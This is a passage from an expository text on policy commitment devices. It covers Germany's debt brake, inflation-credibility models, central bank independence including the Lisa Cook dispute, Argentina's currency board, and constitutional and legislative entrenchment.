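Germany has used several of these procedures together. In 2009, parliament wrote a limit on public borrowing, the *debt brake*, into the constitution, the Basic Law. *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget* (Uebelmesser, 2023) explains that the federal limit has applied since 2016, after a transition, and allows net borrowing of up to 0.35 per cent of GDP, adjusted for the economic cycle. The adjustment is a verifiable trigger that lets the government borrow more in a downturn and requires it to borrow less in an upturn.

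The debt brake also has an emergency clause. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can vote to exceed the limit after a natural disaster or in an unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and seriously harms public finances. The vote needs a majority of all members and must come with a plan for repaying the extra debt. Most German governments have such a majority, so the vote alone is not much of an obstacle.

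The Bundestag used the clause during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021, it declared an emergency and authorised an extra €60 billion of borrowing, which the government turned out not to need. In February 2022, a second supplementary budget retroactively moved the €60 billion into a fund for climate and energy projects, so that the government could borrow the money in later years but count it as debt for 2021. The government argued that investment in climate protection and digitalisation would help the economy recover from the pandemic.

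In November 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the budget void after 197 members of parliament from the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies (CDU/CSU) challenged it. The court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), gives three reasons, each sufficient alone. Parliament had not shown how the spending was connected to the emergency, had used one year's emergency declaration to borrow in other years, and had passed the 2021 budget change after 2021 was over. As a result of the ruling, the climate fund lost €60 billion.

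The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* made the emergency clause harder to use. The clause does not explicitly require a causal link between the emergency and the borrowing, but the judgment's headnotes do. Parliament has wide discretion in judging whether the link exists, but in return it must explain its judgement. The explanation must become more detailed as the emergency recedes and as parliament uses the clause again, and it must cover whether earlier measures worked. Each emergency declaration also expires at the end of the financial year.

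The court checks whether the reasons for emergency borrowing are plausible, which is a sensible way to handle private information. Judges can't work out how much a government should borrow in a pandemic, and the court said it would not review whether emergency borrowing was proportionate. Plausibility is easier to judge, and false reasons are harder to sustain when parliament has to account for its previous results. But a government with lawyers and a majority can learn which explanations the court will accept. Later in 2023, the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year, the fourth in a row.

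The ruling also left less room for disagreement within the government. In November 2024, the governing coalition collapsed after the finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused to suspend the debt brake again to pay for support to Ukraine. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, had defended such restraint, arguing that returning to the debt brake would leave room to borrow in the next crisis.

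In March 2025, parliament changed the rule itself, a change that requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Defence and some other security spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects is exempt. The federal states, which previously could not run structural deficits, may together borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP. The limit and the emergency clause still apply to other federal spending.

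The CDU/CSU, which had defended the debt brake in court and in the election campaign a few weeks earlier, voted for the change along with the Social Democrats and the Greens. They held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag because they would fall just short of a two-thirds majority in the new one. The supermajority requirement therefore affected the timing of the change but did not prevent it.

A revision reflects learning if an earlier self with the same information would approve of it, and the defence exemption seems to pass this test fairly well. Few of the people who wrote the debt brake in 2009 were planning for a large war in Europe and doubts about American protection. The infrastructure fund is harder to judge. Roads and railways wear out predictably, so the need for repairs was not really news, though the people who wrote the rule may have underestimated how much it would discourage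 investment. Correcting an honest error of that kind looks the same from outside as giving in to the wish to spend.

The new government set up an expert commission in 2025 to propose a more permanent reform. The three parties behind the 2025 change did not win enough seats in that year's election to pass another amendment on their own, so they would also need votes from the Left party or the far-right AfD. This makes the current version hard to revise, even if it is a bad one.

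### Do fiscal rules work?

We can't tell from Germany's experience how much its governments would have borrowed without the debt brake, but we might be able to by comparing countries. Halac and Yared cite a count of 92 countries with fiscal rules in 2015. They also cite International Monetary Fund estimates that governments comply with the limits only about half the time, and less often when institutions are weak, limits are strict or budgets have taken a bad shock. In the European Union, governments that broke the rules paid 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more interest than those that kept them.

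Compliance is a poor measure of success, though. In the spending example, the government always complied with the limit of 4, but that limit did almost nothing. Society was much better off under the limit of 0, even though the government broke it every tenth year. The interest rates are hard to interpret too, because investors may be reacting to the debt rather than to the broken rule.

A fiscal rule should be judged by how much governments borrow compared with what they would have borrowed without it. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter combined 30 studies in a 2018 meta-analysis. Overall, the studies suggested that rules restrain deficits, but the evidence was weaker in those that seriously tried to account for selection.

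Studies of fiscal rules face the same selection problem that led economists to choose at random who would be offered a savings account. Voters who dislike debt may elect governments that both borrow less and adopt fiscal rules, in which case researchers may mistake the effect of voters' preferences for the effect of the rule. The bias can also run the other way, since some countries adopt rules because their debts are already out of control, which makes the rules look less effective than they are. Researchers can't assign constitutions at random, so they have to look for something that makes a country more likely to adopt a rule without otherwise affecting its budget. This is hard to find because most of what leads a country to limit its borrowing also affects how much it wants to borrow.

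## Reputation, independent central banks and currency pegs

A government that breaks a promise loses people's trust, and fear of that loss may be enough to make it keep the promise. If it isn't, the government can hand the decision to someone less tempted to break it, or pass a law that makes breaking the promise ruinous.

### Trust as the penalty

In Barro and Gordon (1983), the inflation game repeats every year. People expect the promised inflation rate as long as last year's inflation matched what they expected. If the policymaker surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate the next year. Inflation that year matches their expectation, so they then expect the promised rate again.

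In the version of the model with output x = p − pᵉ and no shocks, keeping a promise of zero inflation gives a loss of Lk² each year. Cheating reduces the loss to Lk²/(1 + L), a gain of

Lk² − Lk²/(1 + L) = L²k²/(1 + L).

The following year's loss is then L(1 + L)k² instead of Lk², so a year of lost trust costs L²k². If the policymaker multiplies next year's losses by a discount factor δ, the promise holds when

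δL²k² ≥ L²k²/(1 + L), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + L).

With L = k = 1, cheating gains 0.5 this year and loses 1 next year, so δ must be at least one half. The temptation k does not affect this minimum because it raises the gain and the punishment in the same proportion. Caring more about output (a higher L) makes the promise easier to keep because it raises the punishment faster than the gain. With L = 3, a δ of one quarter is enough.

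Barro and Gordon's own result is less encouraging because any discounting of the future makes zero inflation impossible to sustain. In their model, the benefit of surprise inflation is proportional to the surprise, and the gain from a year of cheating exactly equals the loss from the year of distrust that follows. Since the loss comes later, discounting makes it smaller than the gain. The lowest inflation rate the policymaker can credibly promise is a fraction (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the discretionary rate, or about 5 per cent of it when the discount factor δ is 0.9. Barro and Gordon acknowledge that the exact equality of gain and loss results from the cost function they chose.

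Looser promises are easier to keep because the policymaker gains less by breaking them. In the version with L = k = 1, a policymaker with a δ of 0.25 can't sustain zero inflation but can sustain a rate of one third, which is still much better than the discretionary rate of 1.

### Where reputation fails

Nobody can punish a policymaker for cheating in the last year of a game. If everyone knows which year is the last, they will expect discretion that year, whatever the policymaker did before. That removes the punishment for cheating in the second-to-last year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

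Reputation can still work when a policymaker's end date is uncertain, but the chance of leaving office has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily. Suppose a minister has a discount factor δ of 0.95, has a 60 per cent chance of losing office before next year, and does not care what happens after that. The effective discount factor is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, which is too low to sustain zero inflation when L is 1. Barro and Gordon expect high inflation in wartime partly because governments at war care less about the future.

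They also mention a possible solution to the last-year problem, from work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. If people are unsure what the policymaker wants, a policymaker who is tempted to break a promise may keep it for a while to look like one who isn't.

Shocks also make it harder for reputation to sustain a promise. With L = k = 1, a policymaker who breaks a zero-inflation promise after a shock of −1 gains 2, compared with 0.5 when there is no shock, and a year of distrust is too small a penalty to prevent it. A policymaker who relies on reputation therefore has to make a looser promise for bad times, and people have to be able to tell when times are bad.

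People also have to be able to see when a promise is broken. Stokey discusses a central bank that promises a rate of money growth to a public that sees only inflation, which also depends on events the bank doesn't control. The public can withdraw its trust when inflation exceeds some threshold, but it will then sometimes punish a bank that kept its word.

Suppose an honest bank exceeds the threshold one year in ten and a cheating bank one year in two. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points. With L = k = 1, the bank loses at most 1 from a year of distrust, so the expected loss from cheating is at most 0.4, less than the gain of 0.5. Two years of distrust could deter a patient bank from cheating, but an honest bank would then spend about a sixth of its time being punished for bad luck.

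Barro and Gordon's model does not determine how long distrust should last. If punishments never happen, permanent distrust looks best because it is the strongest deterrent. Once mistakes are possible, a limited period is probably better. Many periods are consistent with rational behaviour, and so is an outcome in which the public never trusts the policymaker and the policymaker never earns its trust. Barro and Gordon say they have no satisfactory way to choose between these outcomes. The model therefore explains how reputation can sustain a promise without a law, but it does little to show how a government without a reputation could acquire one.

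### Appointing someone stricter

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. This banker has full discretion but is less tempted to misuse it.

In the inflation model, suppose society's weight on output is L and the banker's is A. Under discretion the banker produces average inflation of Ak and lets a share 1/(1 + A) of each shock reach output. Society's expected loss is

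Lk² + A²k² + s²(L + A²)/(1 + A)²,

which is smallest when

A(1 + A)³k² = (L − A)s².

If A were zero, the left side would be zero and the right side positive. If A equalled L, the reverse would be true. The best A therefore lies between zero and L. A banker who shares society's weight responds to shocks as well as possible but produces needless inflation, so making the banker slightly stricter lowers inflation and barely worsens the response to shocks. A banker who cares only about inflation ignores shocks, and would do less harm by reacting to them a little. In his abstract, Rogoff describes the ideal weight on inflation as "large, but finite".

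With L = k = 1 and a variance of 1, the best A is about 0.31 and the expected loss is 1.73, compared with 2 under the rigid rule and 2.5 under discretion. With a variance of 3, the best A is about 0.48 and the expected loss is 2.92, compared with 4 under the rigid rule and 3.5 under discretion. A banker with A = 0 would reproduce the rigid rule and one with A = L would reproduce discretion, so the best appointee can do no worse than either, and in both examples does better.

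The drawback is a worse response to large shocks. With A at 0.31, about three quarters of each shock reaches output, whereas society would prefer half. Lohmann's power of dismissal, which the government can use only by incurring a penalty, is meant to correct this weakness.

### Paying for low inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a contract could remove the inflation bias without this sacrifice. The banker shares society's aims but also loses pay or standing in proportion to inflation. In the model, a penalty of 2Lk for each point of inflation changes the banker's choice from

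p = Lk − Le/(1 + L) to p = −Le/(1 + L),

which is the best state-contingent rule.

This works because k raises the benefit of another point of inflation by the same amount whatever the shock. A constant penalty per point cancels that increase without changing the response to shocks. The enforcer needs to know only the inflation rate, so the banker has no reason to misreport the shock. Walsh found that the contract works even when the central bank has private information.

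Few governments would like administering the contract. With L = k = 1, it charges the banker 2 for each point of inflation and so pays a bonus of 2 for each point of deflation. After a good shock of +1, the banker would receive a bonus of 1 for making prices fall and output shrink. The government may not want to enforce the contract in bad years either, as McCallum objected.

Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* achieves the same result less awkwardly. Society sets the bank's inflation target below the rate society wants, by the amount of the inflation bias. A bank with L = k = 1 and a target of −1 will deliver zero inflation on average. This beats Rogoff's conservative central banker in the basic model, but the bank will miss its official target year after year, which is not good for its reputation.

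Both schemes assume that the inflation bias is the same every year. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, consider wage-setters who know something about the coming shock before they sign contracts. If they expect a slump, they also expect the bank to inflate, so the bias is larger that year. A constant penalty can't remove a bias that varies, so a stricter banker is useful again.

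### Do independent central banks cause low inflation?

Appointing a strict central banker helps only if the government can't dismiss them once wages are set, so economists study the legal independence of central banks. The best-known comparison, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), covered 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent a year, while Italy, New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged over 7. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment.

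Central bank independence seemed to bring benefits without drawbacks. Issing (2026), in *Independence of the central bank*, recalls that many governments made their central banks independent around 1990 because of studies like this one. He thinks the low inflation that followed largely confirmed the findings, with the notable exception of the price increases after 2020.

However, the comparison has the same selection problem as studies of fiscal rules. Germans who remembered hyperinflation might have insisted on low inflation whatever the central bank's legal status. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both an independent bank and stable prices. In that case, a country that copied the law without similar political support for low inflation would gain little.

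Newer studies follow many countries over time, so they can compare inflation before and after a reform in the same country, which removes the effect of national attitudes that don't change. *Why central bank independence matters* (2025), a research summary carried by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports on 155 central banks over 50 years and concludes that independent ones are better at keeping prices stable. A European Central Bank text in Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* adds that reforms had the greatest effect in democracies, in countries with flexible exchange rates, and in countries without a formal monetary target. That pattern makes sense if independence is a commitment device, because a dictator can ignore a law that makes the central bank independent, and a country with a peg or a target already has a commitment device.

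But attitudes change, and a government that has decided to fight inflation may make its central bank independent as part of the same effort. Evidence on timing is mixed. Reforms tended to come before inflation fell in advanced economies, but soon after it fell in emerging and developing economies. The latter pattern looks more like governments locking in a success already achieved.

Other forces also pushed inflation down worldwide. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation*, argue that economic and political pressures on central banks explain much of the movement in inflation over four decades, and that these pressures now point towards higher inflation. A brief from SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum, reports that economists still don't fully agree on how much independence matters. Given the evidence, independence likely lowers inflation,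 at least in democracies, but probably by less than the 1993 comparison suggested.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers mostly measure independence by what the law says. By that measure it is still increasing. IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, cites a count in which reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7. But Rogoff himself wrote in 2019 that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*). A government can leave the law unchanged and replace the governor. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

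### The fight over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to do so until August 2025, when Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to fire a governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) explains that the court protected the Fed's governors from dismissal at will on the same day that it removed this protection from the heads of other agencies. The court did not say exactly what counts as cause for dismissal. It accepted neither the position of Trump's lawyers, who wanted the White House to decide this without judicial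 review, nor that of Cook's lawyers, who wanted to limit cause to inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance.

The court did require notice and a chance to respond. In October, Trump set up a committee to hear the allegations and advise him on whether he had cause. Its three members all work in his administration, and one is his chief economic adviser. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook declined on 17 November to attend a hearing then planned for December. The committee answers to Trump, who wants lower rates, so it is hardly an outside certifier. Cook's protection therefore depends on how closely judges examine the committee's reasons.

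So far the delegation has held on interest rates, where it matters most. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to chair the Fed from May 2026, has said his top priority is returning inflation to the 2 per cent target. In September the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, although Trump had publicly opposed increases. MundoNow's *Trump Creates Committee to Investigate Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) gives the vote as 12 to 0. Trump seems to have appointed someone stricter on inflation than himself, as Rogoff recommended, though presumably for different reasons.

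Staggered terms also help, because a new chair inherits a board that other presidents chose. Krishna Guha, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, thinks Trump believes that a hostile board is constraining Warsh. A president who could remove governors one by one could quickly build a majority.

However, one more vote on the other side would have changed the Supreme Court's ruling. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation into the previous chair, Jerome Powell, and dropped it after one Republican senator threatened to block the nomination of his successor. Powell has apparently decided to remain on the board so that Trump can't fill his seat. The law protecting the Fed is still a commitment device, but its strength depends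 on who sits on the Court, in the Senate and on the Fed's board.

The dispute is partly about time inconsistency and partly an ordinary disagreement about policy. Trump says openly that he wants cheaper borrowing for households, businesses and the government. The law on dismissal protects the Fed whether the pressure comes from time inconsistency or from a disagreement about policy.

### Argentina ties the peso to the dollar

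A government that trusts neither its reputation nor its central bank can fix its currency to another country's. Everyone can see the exchange rate each day, so they notice a breach at once. In a model by Atkeson and Kehoe that Stokey reviews, a central bank that could commit itself would choose whichever target gave steadier inflation. One that can't may do better with a peg, even if inflation then varies somewhat more, because a target everyone can see keeps it from losing the public's trust by accident.

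Ordinary pegs are easy to abandon, as the lira's was in 1992. Argentina tried to make its peg harder to abandon by writing it into law. Prices had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in 1989 and more than 2,000 per cent in 1990, and the central bank's announcements had little credibility. In March 1991, Congress passed the Convertibility Law, designed by the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo. It obliged the central bank to sell dollars at 10,000 australes each and to back the money it issued with foreign reserves. In January 1992, a new peso replaced 10,000 australes, so one peso bought one dollar.

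Economists call such an arrangement a *currency board*. The central bank can issue pesos only when it acquires dollars, so it can't print money to pay for government spending or to rescue banks. If people take dollars out of the country, the money supply shrinks and interest rates rise automatically. Argentina's version was slightly looser because the bank could count some of the Argentine government's dollar bonds as reserves. But changing the exchange rate required a new law, so ministers couldn't do it quickly and in secret.

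Inflation fell below 5 per cent by 1994, and the economy grew quickly. After Mexico devalued in December 1994, Argentine depositors withdrew almost a fifth of their money within a few months. Output fell by about 3 per cent in 1995 and unemployment passed 18 per cent, but the government kept the peg, and growth returned the next year. The government's willingness to accept a recession made its promise to keep the peg more believable.

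From 1998 the shocks were larger and came close together. Russia's default made lenders wary of countries like Argentina, export prices fell, and the dollar rose, taking the peso with it. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall sharply. A floating peso would have fallen too. Under the peg, Argentina needed lower wages and prices instead, and these fell only slowly.

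If the peso was 20 per cent too expensive, closing the gap would have taken about six years, because Argentine prices were falling by about 1 per cent a year while American prices rose by 2 or 3 per cent. Argentina went into a recession that lasted four years. The Convertibility Law had stopped the government from printing money but not from borrowing. It had borrowed heavily during the good years, so it could not easily spend more to soften the slump.

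By 2001 the government was loosening the rules that constrained it. It removed the central bank's governor in April, and in June Congress approved a plan to link the peso to the euro as well as the dollar. There were economic arguments for the change, but it showed depositors that the law could be revised. They withdrew their money faster, and in December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Deadly riots followed, the president resigned, and his successor defaulted on more than $80 billion of public debt. Congress ended convertibility in January 2002, and by the middle of the year a dollar cost almost four pesos.

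Leaving the peg did so much damage partly because people had believed the promise to keep it. Most bank loans and deposits were in dollars, although most borrowers earned pesos, so a devaluation would multiply their debts. That prospect helped deter governments from abandoning the peg. When it ended, the government converted dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos and dollar loans at one peso, which spared borrowers but left depositors and banks with large losses. Output fell by a further 11 per cent in 2002, and more than half the population was in poverty by the end of the year. The public bore most of the penalty, the opposite of what Obstfeld thought an escape clause needed.

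Economists still disagree about how much the peg was to blame. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, mainly blamed government borrowing, and Steve Hanke, who advises countries on currency boards, said that Argentina never had a true one. Hong Kong's experience lends them some support, since it kept its peg through years of falling prices after 1998, with low public debt and very large reserves. But a rule that works only if the government is prudent about everything else is poorly suited to a government that adopted it for lack of prudence. Argentina's economy also grew by 8 or 9 per cent a year from 2003, which suggests that the exchange rate had been a real part of the problem, though high export prices helped.

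The inflation model's condition for preferring a rigid rule, (1 + L)k² > s², probably held by a wide margin in Argentina in 1991, when the inflation bias was enormous. By 1999 the shocks were much larger and the condition may no longer have held, but eight years of dollar contracts had made leaving the peg more damaging. Estonia and Bulgaria also ran currency boards, and ended them without a crisis by adopting the euro at the pegged rate, in 2011 and 2026. Argentina had not arranged a similar exit. It could have left the peg with the least damage around 1997, when the economy was growing by 8 per cent and large amounts of foreign money were coming in, but few politicians would have risked abandoning a policy that seemed to be working so well.

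## Binding by constitution, statute and contract

The politicians whom Argentina's Convertibility Law restrained could still repeal it, and in 2002 they did.

Law usually strengthens a promise by adding an outside enforcer. If a builder takes a deposit and disappears, the customer can sue, and the state will make the builder pay. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, notes that this enforcement helps people trade when one side has to perform first. But a state has no larger state above it to enforce its own promises. Thomas Hobbes concluded in 1651 that no law could bind a sovereign, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound."

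Law also lets people bind others while claiming to bind themselves, so it matters who wrote a commitment as well as who enforces it.

### Constitutions and the people they bind

Comparisons between constitutions and Ulysses are old. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who pointed out that even the kings of Persia, whom their subjects worshipped as gods, could not repeal established laws. Spinoza's evidence was chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, though that story shows how an irrevocable law can do harm. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but the king. When Daniel prays anyway, Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, finds that he can't change the decree, and has him thrown to the lions.

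The usual defence of constitutional limits is that a community in a calm period can foresee that it will panic in a war or crisis. It therefore writes down the rights it wants to respect even then, and authorises judges to strike down laws that violate them. Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

Stephen Holmes gave a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes replied that a crowd has no collective will until it has settled how to make decisions. If the losers of each vote could reopen the question of how to vote, the community would never decide anything. A fixed procedure therefore enables later generations to make collective decisions, which they could not otherwise do even if they were perfectly rational.

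Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, attacked the comparison with Ulysses. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's objections and tries to answer them. Waldron thinks Holmes's argument isn't about precommitment, because a community that settles on a voting procedure isn't trying to rule out any particular decision. A bill of rights does rule out decisions, but there the comparison fails for two reasons. First, Ulysses is one man who knows the song will cloud his judgement, whereas citizens disagree about rights in good faith, even when they are calm. If one generation's majority entrenches its view and the next generation's majority holds another, nobody is entitled to call the older view the community's real one. Second, Ulysses gave his crew an exact order, whereas judges have to work out what a phrase like "freedom of speech" requires.

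In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron gives the example of a woman who settles on a religious faith after years of doubt, locks up her theological books and tells a friend never to give her the key. Months later her doubts return and she asks for it. A friend who refuses her is siding with her earlier belief against her present doubts, whereas keeping car keys from a drunk driver respects the driver's sober judgement.

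Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also apply to parliamentary government, which Waldron regards as self-government. Members of parliament are also a small group who use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens. Kis thinks that a community can reasonably bind itself to a procedure because that procedure is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even if nobody's judgement is impaired by drink or enchantment. This seems right, but people who disagree about rights will often disagree about which procedure gets rights correct, so the dispute recurs over the choice of procedure.

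Waldron also argues that a delay would be enough to deal with panics, since they pass quickly. That may be true of a panic that lasts a few weeks, but a delay is less useful in a war that lasts for years, when the pressure to suspend rights may outlast any waiting period short enough to be practical.

By 2000 Elster had largely given up his original comparison. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. He also doubted that constitutions could bind a society as the ropes did, because there is nobody outside the society to enforce the constraint. The American constitution illustrates the first problem, since the people who wrote its amendment rule are dead and the rule now restrains others. An amendment needs the agreement of three quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest, with less than 5 per cent of the population,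 could block one that everyone else wanted.

Elster's original comparison with Ulysses still fits some cases, such as a ban on surprise inflation, which every household would support until wages were set. In these cases, each person who loses an option also gains from losing it. A limit on what a minority may do, or one that protects the property of the people who drafted it, is harder to defend this way.

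Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, thinks that both sides start from the mistaken belief that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. Even if she is right, a commitment imposed by somebody else needs another justification, and the obvious candidate is that it benefits the people bound by it.

### Why the powerful obey

A president with an army and a majority could ignore a constitution, whoever it is for. Levinson asks why presidents don't do this all the time.

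Judges have no troops, so the common answer that courts enforce constitutional limits leaves open why powerful people obey judges. James Madison, who did much to design the American constitution, expected bills of rights to be "parchment barriers" whenever a majority wanted to violate them. In 1788 he predicted that in an alarming rebellion the authorities would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court, even if the text forbade it. He preferred to give power to people who would want to use it in the right way, and he expected a large republic to contain so many factions that no single one could easily oppress the rest.

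Levinson points out that Madison's solution works only if the people who receive power have the right incentives and the arrangement that gives them power is itself hard to change. Madison never explained what would make the arrangement hard to change. A majority that can revoke a right should also be able to replace the electoral system that protects it. Levinson finds the same gap in modern accounts of independent courts and central banks as commitment devices.

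He fills it with several mechanisms from social science. First, people need a settled way of making decisions, and agreeing on a new one may be so hard that even those who lose under the old one prefer to keep it. Second, political parties, lobbyists and lawyers spend years learning how to win under the existing system, and that effort would be wasted if the system changed. Third, rivals who expect to take turns in power deal with each other repeatedly.

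Suppose two parties each expect to govern half the time. In any year the governing party can ignore the courts, which gains it 2 and costs the opposition 3. Once either party does so, both will do it from then on, and each will lose an average of 0.5 a year. A governing party that multiplies each later year's losses by a further factor of δ will hold back if

0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.8.

Now suppose one party expects to govern 70 per cent of the time. Without effective courts it would gain an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 a year, so it has no reason to obey the courts, however patient it is. In this example both parties will obey the courts only while neither expects to govern more than 60 per cent of the time.

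The same commitment device can succeed in one decade and fail in another. When the Federalists lost power in the United States in 1801, they tried to keep some of it by filling the courts with their own judges. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law that had created the new judgeships, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission. Little in the constitution's text stopped them, and the courts were not yet an institution that both parties relied on.

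Self-interest may not fully explain why people obey a constitution. Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, argues that some feel morally obliged to accept what the community has decided. That feeling could lead them to obey even when it isn't in their interest, though it is hard for an outsider to tell whether an official is acting from conscience or long-term self-interest.

### One legislature and the next

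Writing a promise into an ordinary statute is easier than amending a constitution, but in the United States and Britain the traditional rule is that one legislature can't bind the next. Lawyers call a statute *entrenched* if it is harder to repeal than it was to enact. Ohio "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. A later legislature moved the seat, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1879 that the earlier law could not prevent the move.

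Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should drop this rule. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later legislature could repeal the two-thirds requirement by simple majority and then repeal the ban, but the drafters can prevent this by making the requirement apply to itself as well. Later legislatures could still evade the law, for instance by ordering the park police to ignore cyclists or by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". Courts deal with such evasions whenever they apply tax law, so Posner and Vermeule don't regard them as a special difficulty.

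Posner and Vermeule think entrenchment would be useful for some of the reasons familiar from the study of time inconsistency. Lenders might accept a lower interest rate if a future government needed a supermajority to default. Legislatures could also choose how stable each law should be. They can already make a law less stable than usual by giving it an expiry date, and the two see no good reason to stop them from making a law more stable.

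The usual objection to entrenchment is that it frustrates later majorities. Posner and Vermeule reply that a majority could also keep bicycles out of the park by replacing the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wanted cyclists back would then have to pay for new concrete. Nobody thinks this is unconstitutional, though it too makes the later majority's preferred policy harder to adopt. Posner and Vermeule conclude that an institutional obstacle is no worse than a physical one.

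Entrenching a clause differs from laying gravel in ways that matter for commitment devices. The majority that lays the gravel has to pay for it, which discourages it from binding its successors for trivial reasons, whereas an entrenching clause takes little effort to write. Successors can also get rid of the gravel if they want bicycles enough to pay for concrete, but a 60 per cent majority facing a two-thirds requirement can't get its way however much it cares. If entrenchment were freely available, a party about to lose an election would have every reason to entrench its whole programme.

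The traditional rule against legislative entrenchment is hard to defend, because a legislature has many other ways to bind its successors. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which puts a legal obstacle in the way of repeal, from functional entrenchment, which changes who votes or who decides. They call the case for policing only the formal kind "uneasy". A party that appoints sympathetic judges for life may bind its successors more tightly than a clause restricting repeal would.

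A well-drafted clause does not enforce itself either. Posner and Vermeule's main example of successful entrenchment was the US Senate's rule on ending debate. Its supermajority requirement also protected the rule against amendment, and later Senates had obeyed it as of 2002. But in 2013 a simple majority of senators voted to reinterpret the rule so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 another majority extended this to Supreme Court nominations. Neither vote changed the rule's text. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenchment, but an entrenched rule that no one enforces depends on the same mutual restraint as the rest of the constitution.

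A weaker device may therefore be more useful. The National Emergencies Act provides that a later law overrides it only if that law names the act and declares that it is doing so. A simple majority can still repeal the act. The requirement is aimed at exceptions that a lobbyist slips into a long bill and few members notice, and it barely hinders a majority that knowingly changes its mind. Such a requirement would not have protected the deficit limits that Congress set in the Gramm-Rudman law of 1985, since later majorities raised those limits openly.

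### Paying to change the rule

Governments can also bind their successors by contract, so that changing the policy costs money, as in *U.S. v. Winstar Corp* (1996). In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were failing, and the government's insurance fund could not afford to close them all and pay off their depositors. So regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers treat the amount they paid above the value of what they had bought as an asset, called *supervisory goodwill*, and count it towards their required capital.

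In 1989 Congress tightened the capital rules and ended this treatment. Some of the buyers had to find new capital at once, and many failed, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Three sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Congress could change the law but that the contracts had made the government responsible for the risk of such a change, so it owed damages. The case went back to a lower court to settle the amount (Department of Justice, 1998). Murphy, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, counted over 200 similar cases pending.

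The incentives resemble those in the flood plain example. The government wanted buyers to expect generous treatment until the takeovers were complete, and after that it no longer needed to be generous. But Congress also had a legitimate reason to change its mind, since the crisis had shown that thrifts with little real capital were dangerous. An outsider would find it difficult to tell how much of the 1989 law came from the temptation to withdraw the generous treatment and how much from what Congress had learned in the crisis.

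Damages can deter rule changes that are worth less than they cost and allow those that are worth more, without anyone having to decide which is which. Suppose a change would cost a thrift 50 and is worth 30 to the public. The government will make the change if it owes no compensation, but not if it owes 50 in damages. If regulators then discover that the old rule endangers the insurance fund, so that the change is worth 80, the government will make it and pay the damages. The earlier government would have wanted the same choices, because it would have had to offer the thrift 50 for accepting the risk of a change. Under an entrenched statute, the change would need a supermajority whether it was worth 30 or 80.

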